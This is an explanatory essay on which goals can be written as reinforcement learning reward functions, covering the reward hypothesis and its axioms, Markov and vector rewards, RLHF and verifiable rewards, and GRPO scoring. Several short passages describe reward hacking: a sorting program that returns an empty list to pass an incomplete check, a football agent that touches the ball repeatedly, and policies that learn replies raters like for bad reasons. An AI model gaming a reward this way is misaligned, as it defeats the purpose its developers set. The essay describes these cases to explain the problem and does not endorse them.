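# Verifiable goals and human judgement in reinforcement learning: which objectives can be written as reward functions

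## Goals, rewards and the difference between checking and judging

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make high rewards more likely. For decades researchers used these methods mainly on games, robots and control problems. More recently developers have also used them to train large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

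Some goals, called verifiable goals, are easy to turn into a number. For example, a machine can check whether a program passes its tests. Being helpful, tactful or well written is a judged goal, which means that human evaluation settles whether an answer has met it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the usual distinction, calling a task verifiable when an answer can be measured against a definitive ground truth and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. It is hard to say how far a judged goal can be turned into a reward, or what is lost in doing so.

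### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a chess program or a chatbot. At each step it takes an action, and its environment returns a new situation and a reward. The agent's policy is how it chooses actions, and training changes that policy. In their university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) define the reward for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

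Nearly every move in that scheme earns nothing, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening to another. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's (2025) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a single reward of 1 when it reaches its destination. If it arrives after 15 steps, the return is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. If it takes 17 steps, the return is about 0.84. The shorter route therefore has a slightly higher return, although the reward function contains nothing about speed. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count. Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the goal of training is the highest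 average return.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and we can treat each token as an action that earns 0 until the last. Murphy also describes a simpler approach, which treats the whole answer as a single action. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and the episode ends. Discounting hardly matters because there is only one reward. The reward function is then a rule that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number.

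In the algorithm that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the goal affects training only through the scores given to the model's answers. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful answer comes out at roughly +1.7 and each failure at −0.6. Training then makes answers like the successful ones more probable and answers like the failures less so. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

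### A sorting program and a frightened parent

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers. A simple reward function runs the program on some lists and returns 1 if every output is right and 0 if any is wrong. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives a similar example, a Fibonacci function with three tests that check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Sorting allows a stricter check, because a few lines of code can confirm, for any input, that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items in the input. Those two conditions fully define "sorted", so the check needs no human judgement.

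Suppose a parent writes at two in the morning that their small child has a high fever, says they are scared, and asks what to do. A good reply is medically accurate, lists the signs that would mean going to a hospital immediately, and puts them where a frightened person will see them. It also calms the parent without dismissing the worry.

Awarding a point for each warning sign the reply mentions would give the top score to an exhaustive list, which might terrify the parent and bury the one sign that matters. Parents asked for a rating would probably rate a soothing reply highly even if it left out something vital, because they have no way of knowing that anything was missing. The child's recovery is also a poor measure, though it sounds more objective, because most fevers pass whatever a chatbot wrote, and recovery doesn't show how the parent coped during the night.

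Lambert's book gives a milder example, in which a user is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. The advice is nearly the same, so a program that checked only the advice would probably give the two replies similar scores, even though most people in a panic would care which one they got.

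So part of the fever reply can be checked, but the rest is harder, and so is deciding how much weight to give each part.

### Representing a goal, computing it, pursuing it

The complaint that nobody can write a given goal as a reward runs together several different worries, and they call for different remedies.

One worry, about representation, is that there may be no reward function that ranks behaviour the way the goal does. The reward hypothesis, a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. Abel and Herrmann show their students an apparently trivial task, "always go in the same direction", that cannot be expressed by rewards that depend only on the current step. A suitable reward plainly exists for the sorting program. One exists for the fever reply if, of any two replies, one is in fact better or both are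 equally good, which is doubtful when accuracy, brevity and kindness favour different replies.

A reward may exist in principle even if nobody can compute it from what they can observe. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from objectives such as minimising a passenger's discomfort, which no instrument measures directly, and has the designer reward proxies, which are measurable quantities that take the place of the goal. If no proxy exists, the paper recommends breaking the objective into more concrete pieces and trying again. The chat log doesn't record the parent's state of mind after reading the reply, so any reward for it has to use a proxy.

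A computable reward that agrees with the goal on every answer anyone has looked at can still fail in training, because training searches for whatever scores highest, including answers nobody had in mind. If the reward checks only the half of the sorting rule that requires ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list gets full marks. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) calls an objective underspecified when behaviour other than the intended behaviour would also be optimal under it. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Getting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called reward hacking.

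Addressing one of these concerns does little to address the others. For instance, hiring more raters may give a better estimate of what parents find helpful, but it doesn't stop a policy from learning replies that raters like for bad reasons.

### Where the number comes from

Two training methods dominate for language models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a network learns to predict which one they prefer. This preference model's score then serves as the reward. Lambert traces the method to problems where a reward function is hard to design by hand.

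Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference model with a verifier, a program that checks answers. In the simplest version, it returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Lambert and his co-workers coined the term in 2024, after first planning to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because many coding problems have no single true answer to store, but tests can still be used to check whether a new solution is correct. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully.

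RLHF and training with verifiers fail for different reasons. A survey with the same title as Lambert's, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), attributes RLHF's problems to noisy feedback from people who differ from one another. Verifiers give cleaner scores, but on hard problems correct answers may be so rare that the model has little to learn from. The survey treats the methods as complements, and developers combine them. For example, the report on the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, alongside comparative scores for tasks without a verifier.

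A reward can come from a fixed rule, a person's opinion, or several sources in between. The sources below are ordered by how much is left to judge once the answer is given, from nothing to everything.

| Source of reward | What produces the score | For the sorting program | For the fever reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | A condition that covers every case | Output ascends and holds the same items as the input | Reply is under 200 words |
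| Test suite | Code that tries the answer on chosen cases | Twenty lists with known results | No real counterpart, since a reply doesn't run |
| Answer key | Comparison with a stored answer | The correct output for one given list | The temperature at which a guideline advises calling a doctor |
| Rubric | A grader who works down a list of weighted criteria | Clear variable names, sensible comments | Names the warning signs (3 points), acknowledges the fear (1 point) |
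| Preference model | A network that predicts which answer people prefer | The more readable of two correct programs | The reply that raters would probably pick |
| Direct human verdict | A person who reads the answer and scores it | A colleague's code review | A rating from a paediatrician or the parent |

Sources further down the table can assess more of a goal like the fever reply, but their scores are less repeatable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, favors the upper rows because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, whereas a learned model is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit. The guide recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible, but acknowledges that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness.

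The rows also overlap. Matching an answer to a key is not purely mechanical, because the same quantity can appear in several forms. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash got results 2.0% better on average in science and mathematics when a model did the matching instead of a standard rule-based tool. When an instruction has several parts, a response may satisfy some requirements and miss others. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) finds right-or-wrong scoring too coarse for such cases, and this is roughly where rubrics become useful. The grader who applies a rubric may be a person or an AI judge (a language model that marks another model's answers).

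Absolute scores tend to be unreliable for jokes, stories and supportive advice. *Tournament Style RL* therefore scores answers by comparing them with a small, fixed set of reference answers already ranked by quality. The comparison still produces a single number, however, and Lambert points out that a preference model at best reduces many dimensions of quality to a single scale.

The bottom row may itself be wrong, so it is risky to treat it as the truth that the rows above it approximate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The parent who likes the soothing reply is a small example. If people err in a consistent direction, collecting more of their verdicts measures the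 error more precisely but does not remove it.

### A disputed boundary

Researchers disagree about what separates the top of that table from the bottom. Some think the two differ in kind. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) holds that human values differ fundamentally from mathematical correctness because nobody can verify them directly.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Majumdar measures how much uncertainty about the right output remains once the prompt is known, as a share of the uncertainty before it was known. This share is split into δᵣ, which further context could remove, and δᵤ, which nothing could remove because it depends on subjective factors with no fixed value. For arithmetic and formal proofs, both are zero. For medical diagnosis, only δᵤ is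 zero, since more tests can help. For open-ended advice, δᵤ is above zero, so on this account some uncertainty about the right output will always remain. The fever reply involves both diagnosis (whether the child is seriously ill) and open-ended advice (how to talk to the parent).

Others think the difference depends on how much effort checking takes and on current techniques. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei links the ease of training on a task to five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can make a task easier to check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), likewise treats a task as verifiable to the extent that a system can practise it, making many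 attempts with little effort and getting an automatic score for each. The essay *reinforcement learning agency and taste* goes further, arguing that because people acquire literary taste from noisy and partial feedback, an external reward can be imperfect as long as it anchors the learner's own sense of quality.

Majumdar's evidence is suggestive but consistent with both views. Top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near a perfect score. Either a real difference in kind or poor grading of writing would produce that pattern. A frightened parent could receive many good replies, but this doesn't settle much, because there are also many correct sorting programs, and Majumdar counts programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. The dispute is about whether "a good reply to this parent" defines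 a set of replies as clearly as "sorts the list" defines a set of programs. Wei's list contains the same difficulty, because engineering can improve speed and scale, but it is much less clear that it can produce agreement about what counts as good.

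## Which goals a reward function can represent at all

Richard Sutton meant his reward hypothesis to cover "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If he is right, helpfulness has a reward function just as sorting does, though we still have to find it. The hypothesis was hard to test for a long time because nobody had defined precisely what counts as a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition and shows that a goal has a reward function of the ordinary kind if and only if it meets five conditions.

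### Goals as preferences between histories

In this account, a history is the complete record of what an agent observed and did, such as the moves of a chess game or the text of a conversation. Having a goal means preferring some histories to others. The environment limits which histories can happen, but the preferences don't depend on how it works.

Most outcomes depend partly on chance, so the preferences also have to rank gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. A language model picks its words partly at random, so choosing between two chatbots means choosing between two gambles over answers. The ranking must therefore cover a model that is excellent 999 times and disastrous once. Bowling and colleagues consider one policy better than another if, from some point in time onwards, it always produces the preferred gamble.

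### The five conditions

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made four of the conditions the basis of utility theory in the 1940s. Suppose the histories are very short, and the agent ends up with an apple, a banana or some chocolate.

*Completeness* means that the agent has a view about every pair of options. Given an apple and a banana, it may prefer either one or like them equally, but it must have an opinion.

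*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. An agent that likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, must like apples at least as much as chocolate.

*Independence* means ignoring whatever two gambles have in common. Bowling and colleagues imagine two coins with the same chance of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, while the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Since tails gives chocolate either way, an agent that prefers apples to bananas should choose the first coin, however rarely heads comes up.

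*Continuity* means that if the agent ranks any three outcomes, such as an apple first, a banana second and chocolate last, it values some gamble between the first and the last exactly as much as getting the second for certain.

The numbers come from the break-even point. If chocolate scores 0, an apple scores 1, and the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, then the banana scores 0.7. Scoring every history this way produces a utility function, u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that ranking gambles by their average utility reproduces all of the agent's preferences if and only if the four conditions hold. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Similarly, Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning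 only through the preferences it helps to express.

Under these four conditions, the reward for each step can be defined as the change in utility that the step causes. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises their sum does what the goal requires. However, each reward may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

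The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, closes this gap. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but may never reverse it. Say the futures are a holiday and a dental appointment, and the step is an hour in a queue. A fair coin decides which future the agent gets, and one of the two has the queue in front of it. If γ is 1 for queueing, the agent doesn't care which future the queue delays, however much it prefers the holiday. If γ is less than 1, delaying the holiday is worse, and the coin needs a bias to make up for it. In symbols, where t·A means "step t, then future A" and ~ means "is exactly as good as":

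[1/(1+γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1+γ)] B ~ [1/(1+γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1+γ)] A

The fractions are the probabilities of heads and tails. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r for each step, and a discount γ for each step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h that might follow it. The interesting half of the proof is short. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. Now take the indifference above, with h as future A and the empty history as future B. Replace each gamble by its average utility and multiply both sides by 1+γ. The left side becomes u(t·h) + γ·0, the right side becomes r(t) + γ(t)u(h), and that is the formula.

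Applying it repeatedly to a history with steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the familiar return, except that the discount can differ from step to step. The theorem has also been written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof. That leaves little room to dispute the mathematics, so the disagreement is about whether real goals meet the conditions.

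### A task that needs memory

Markov reward functions cannot represent some very simple goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that visits two states in turn, has the same two actions available in each, and must choose a different action in each state.

To make this less abstract, suppose a chatbot sends the frightened parent two messages, and the warning signs should appear in exactly one of them. Leaving them out would be dangerous and repeating them would be alarming. A Markov reward for each message depends only on whether it is the first or the second and on whether it contains the warning, so there are four numbers to choose:

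| | Includes the warning | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| First message | a | b |
| Second message | c | d |

The two wanted policies earn a + d (warn, then don't) and b + c (don't, then warn). The two unwanted ones earn a + c (warn twice) and b + d (never warn). Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the wanted policies can't both score higher than both unwanted ones. With a = 3, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 0, both wanted policies earn 3, never warning earns 1, and warning twice earns 5, so training would produce a chatbot that warns twice. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every sum.

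A little memory helps, because the reward for the second message can then depend on whether the first contained the warning. The second message receives a reward of 1 if it includes the warning when the first did not, or omits it when the first did. Everything else receives 0. Both wanted policies then receive a total of 1, and both unwanted ones receive 0. In effect, this splits the state "second message" into "second message, warning given" and "second message, no warning yet". Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and co-workers resolved the example in 2022 with a simple construction of this sort.

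The task breaks temporal γ-indifference, which forbids an opening step from reversing the preference between what follows. A second message without the warning is better than one with it if the first message contained the warning, and worse if it didn't. The task of always going in the same direction can't be written as a reward function for much the same reason, but recording the direction of the previous step fixes this.

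Now suppose the parent should get the warning at least once, so that only silence is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for each warning gives the four policies scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which puts the three acceptable policies above the bad one. But it also makes warning twice the best policy, although the designer had no such preference. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse.

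These aren't freak cases. In small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the problem got worse as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient way to find out. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weights reflect how often the policy takes each action in each state. "This policy beats that one" is therefore a linear inequality, and standard methods can either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establish that there are none. (Abel and Ho's later paraphrase, that every finite environment contains an inexpressible task, is too strong. With one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express any choice.)

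This is probably the least worrying limit for language models. The model's state normally includes the whole text so far, and a reward function that scores a finished conversation takes all of it as input. A household robot or a trading system, by contrast, may have months of history. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over entire histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

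### Limits on averages, and attitudes to risk

Some goals can't be represented by a reward function even with memory. Engineers often want to maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of goal, called a constrained objective, can violate the independence axiom.

In their example, an agent twice chooses left (L) or right (R), so there are four possible histories. The agent could be a driverless taxi that should maximise its earnings while keeping an average safety margin of at least zero. The following figures are invented to fit the pattern of their example. History LL earns 10 with a margin of −1, RL earns 4 with a margin of +1, and RR earns 2 with a margin of +1. Option A is an even gamble between RL and RR, option B is LL for certain, and option C is RR for certain.

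| Option | Average earnings | Average safety margin | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 2.5 | +1 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The taxi's owner must prefer A to B, because B breaks the limit. Mixing each half and half with C gives two mixtures that are both within the limit, so the owner now prefers the one containing B. No reward function can represent this reversal, because if A has a higher average reward than B, the mixture of A and C also has a higher average reward than the mixture of B and C.

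Here the best policy within the limit is an even mixture of LL and RL, which earns 7 with a safety margin of exactly 0. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of lost margin cannot make this mixture the single best policy, whatever the amount. If the amount is below 3, the best policy always takes LL, and if it is above 3, the best policy always takes a safe route. At exactly 3, LL and RL tie at 7, as does every mixture of them.

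When a reward function can't represent a constrained objective, the fault may lie in the goal. Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained objectives violate not only independence but also a condition that is much harder to give up, that the best action after a given history should not depend on things that could have happened but didn't. Under a limit on averages, a taxi that flips a coin to decide how to drive may drive recklessly today because of the careful trips it would have made had the coin landed differently. Similarly, a chatbot's good average would be little comfort to a parent whose child is ill tonight. But limits on average emissions and average error rates are common in engineering and law, and it would be odd to call them all incoherent.

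Goals that penalise risk cause a similar problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Its goal is a high average total, with a penalty for variance. Always taking 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking 1 only after receiving 0 gives a total of exactly 1 every time. This second strategy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but it requires remembering the first amount. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth condition, and a larger state fixes it.

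Other attitudes to risk violate independence itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance too. Bowling and colleagues don't count human irrationality against the reward hypothesis, because a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That argument applies to mistakes, but people who stand by their answers to Allais's questions seem to be describing what they want.

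### When safety comes strictly first

Continuity fails when someone refuses a trade-off at any odds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a goal it calls "safety first", under which any chance of a particular bad outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Someone who thinks this way about a child's death would find no probability of it low enough to accept, so no scalar reward can express the goal.

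Two numbers can represent a preference for avoiding a terrible outcome above all else. Each safe outcome gets the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the terrible outcome gets (−1, 0). The policy with the higher average first number is better, and the average second number matters only in a tie. A policy with a one in a thousand chance of disaster averages −0.001 in first place, so it loses to any safer policy, no matter how useful it is. This lexicographic comparison builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that preferences that meet the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, but not continuity, can always be represented by lists of numbers in order of priority.

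Shakerinava and colleagues show that goals of this kind remain fairly easy to work with. As long as the agent discounts the future, some fixed, deterministic policy is best from every starting point, as with ordinary rewards. Under constrained objectives, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting point.

It is less clear how often anyone has such a goal. Nearly every reply about a sick child carries some risk, so a chatbot that strictly put safety before kindness would give up any amount of kindness to reduce that risk by another billionth. The authors accept that goals without trade-offs may be uncommon, and that an ordinary reward may be good enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if there are only finitely many policies, there is a smallest gap between their different levels of risk, so a large enough penalty for disaster will rank them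 the same way as the strict priority.

### Values that cannot be ranked

Completeness may be the condition that goals based on human judgement violate most often, although it looks less demanding than the others. It allows a judge to be indifferent between two options, ranking them as equal, but not to leave them unranked, and these cases are easy to confuse.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom both Bowling and colleagues and the *Three Dogmas* paper cite, has written about values that may be incomparable, such as justice and mercy. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or weight. Abel and colleagues apply this idea to experiences and ask what common scale would measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Values with no common scale are incommensurable, and some choices between them may have no ranking.

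Philosophers have a test for whether two options that someone can't rank are equally good. Suppose one reply to the parent is more accurate and another is kinder, and an experienced doctor can't say which is better. Fixing a clumsy sentence in the accurate reply would make it slightly better. If the original replies were equally good, the improved one would have to be better than the kinder one. If the doctor still can't choose, the originals were not equal, and no reward function can represent the doctor's view. A reward function that puts neither original ahead must give both the same number, so it gives the improved reply a higher number than the kinder one, a preference the doctor doesn't have.

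Completeness is the assumption that a person can compare every pair of options. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962, partly because the assumption is so demanding. In his theory, a utility function can still agree with every preference the person has, but it also ranks the pairs the person hasn't ranked. A designer can therefore write a reward function for an incomplete goal by accepting rankings that the goal doesn't specify.

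Filling in a missing preference between two replies is sometimes fine, since either will do if neither is better. It is more of a problem when a model fills in the same preference in millions of conversations. For example, a chatbot that always favours kindness when it conflicts with accuracy is following a rule that nobody chose.

Filling the gaps in people's preferences also distorts the evidence. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who must pick one of two answers they find incomparable. They may pick the other answer if they see the same pair on another day. A learner that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality or error, so Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the learner has to drop the assumption.

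It is an open question how often two options are truly incomparable. A doctor comparing two replies may be unsure which is better even though one of them is. Stating the purpose can also make options easier to compare. There may be no general ranking of accuracy and kindness, but there might be one for a reply to a frightened parent at two in the morning, and a prompt usually gives at least that much context.

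### Preferences that go in circles

A group can easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, though a single person rarely does. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies the classic example, the Condorcet paradox, to chatbot answers. One third of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer answer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A reward that followed the majority would have to score answer 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, which is impossible.

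Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, a reward can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no circles of this kind. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways of dividing opinion produce a circle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of a circle quickly approaches 100%, if there are at least three people and their rankings come from a certain random model in which no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than another.

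That result is less damaging to rewards than it sounds, because a single circle of preferences among thousands of mediocre answers would satisfy the theorem but matter little in practice. A more troubling finding is that, under the same model, there is usually no answer that beats all the others by majority vote. But this difficulty comes from majority voting. If everyone scored the answers and the designer averaged the scores, the result would always be a reward, although the designer would have to decide whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

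### One number or several

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They argued that a single-number reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as a preference for or against risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents with several conflicting objectives need a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective.

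One argument is that a weighted sum of scores can't represent some preferences. Suppose one reply scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for kindness, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided replies always gets a total of 5 or more, while the balanced reply gets 4. No choice of weights therefore selects the balanced reply, even though many people would choose it.

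This objection applies more to weighted sums than to single numbers in general. Scoring each reply by the lower of its two marks gives 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced reply scores highest. But the objection applies to single numbers again when rewards add up over time. If one message in a conversation scores 10 and 0 and the next scores 0 and 10, the conversation as a whole does well on both criteria, but the lower marks add up to 0. To judge the whole conversation, the designer has to keep a running total for each criterion, which means storing several numbers rather than one.

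Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vectors are the more general case, because a single number is a vector of length one. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals, which Shuwa Miura proved in 2022, but they add that each of the extra goals breaks at least one of the conditions. Anyone who thinks rational goals must satisfy the conditions would therefore count all the extra goals as mistakes. *Three Dogmas* is less strict and asks researchers to notice what they give up by writing a Markov reward, and to stay open to other ways of stating goals.

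Biology provides some support for this. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), having many drives isn't in itself a problem for the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number. But drives often set a minimum, such as enough water, and leave the animal free beyond it. Minimums that apply to averages break independence and continuity, as the taxi's safety limit does.

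A designer can also state goals in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One such goal is "give the warning eventually, and don't repeat it". A reward machine, which is a small program that moves between stages, can then track progress. Here the stages are "not yet given", "given once" and "repeated", and the reward depends on the stage. This is a more systematic form of the memory repair. Abel and Ho list temporal logic among the goal languages that express more than Markov rewards and still work with standard planning methods. However, temporal logic needs basic statements that are plainly true or false at each moment. "The message contains the warning" is a reasonable candidate, much more so than "the message is kind".

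### Changing the description of the outcome

Adding memory is one way to describe outcomes more fully, and a fuller description can often reconcile preferences with a condition they seem to break. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives a recent example. A designer might care whether the child recovered and also whether the child would have recovered without the chatbot's advice. Such preferences can look incoherent, even circular, when outcomes are described only by what actually happened. They can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions once the description includes what would have happened without the advice.

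Researchers can also narrow a condition, such as independence. Many training methods give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it may prefer tossing a coin between two equally good actions to choosing either one outright. This preference violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness. With this change, the bonus follows from the conditions.

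Both moves are legitimate, but redescribing outcomes without limit can make almost any behaviour look coherent. Allais's gambler, for instance, might count "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". The hypothesis then can't be refuted, because it no longer excludes anything. The richer descriptions also require information that isn't always available. A chat log records whether the warning has already appeared, but no log records what would have happened to the child without the chatbot.

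### A reward that exists but that nobody can write

The theorem implies that any coherent set of preferences has a reward function, including preferences about helpful answers. Suppose a wise paediatrician could compare any two replies to the frightened parent, and any two gambles between replies, without contradiction. If the whole reply counts as a single action, the utility of each reply is its reward. Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank individual replies, because we can number a finite set of replies from worst to best. Independence and continuity matter when we compare policies that usually produce good replies but occasionally produce bad ones.

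Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds the reward. It sorts the possible steps by preference and finds each one's break-even point by adjusting the odds of a gamble until the preference disappears. It gets the discount by comparing a step with the same step taken twice. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, which works very well for a board game, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. The algorithm also needs the preferences at every stage, so it only turns into numbers what somebody already knows about which reply is better.

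There are just as many possible sorting programs, yet two short conditions on the output determine whether any of them has sorted a list. "Helpful" may be a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so it is unclear whether anyone could write such a short rule for helpfulness, and the theorem does not answer that question. The theorem also does not protect against reward hacking if the designer trains on an approximation to the true reward.

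Some verifiable goals cannot be written as reward functions, while some judged goals can. "Solve as many programming problems as possible while keeping average computation under a limit" is highly verifiable, since a machine can measure both quantities exactly. But it violates independence, as the taxi's goal does, so no single reward function ranks policies the way the goal does. If a newspaper editor can say which of any two headlines is better and never contradicts herself, her judged goal does have a reward function, though asking her may be the only way to compute it.

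## Goals a machine can check

A goal may have a reward function and still be hard to train on, because something has to score every answer the model tries. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training the model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Paying people to mark them all would be slow and expensive, whereas a verifier can do it for very little money.

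### How a mark changes the model

Suppose the question is how many minutes there are in three hours, and the stored answer is "180 minutes". The prompt includes an instruction to reason first and then put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. The model writes several answers. A program compares the contents of each box with the stored answer, without checking the reasoning, and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

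The algorithm described earlier, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then turns each mark into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared difference from the group's mean. The table below extends the earlier example, in which two of eight answers were right, to other groups of eight.

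A cap limits how much one training step can change the model, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from an earlier version. All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning is rewarded as much as a sound derivation. DeepSeek chose not to grade the reasoning, hoping the model would find methods that people wouldn't have taught it.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
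|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

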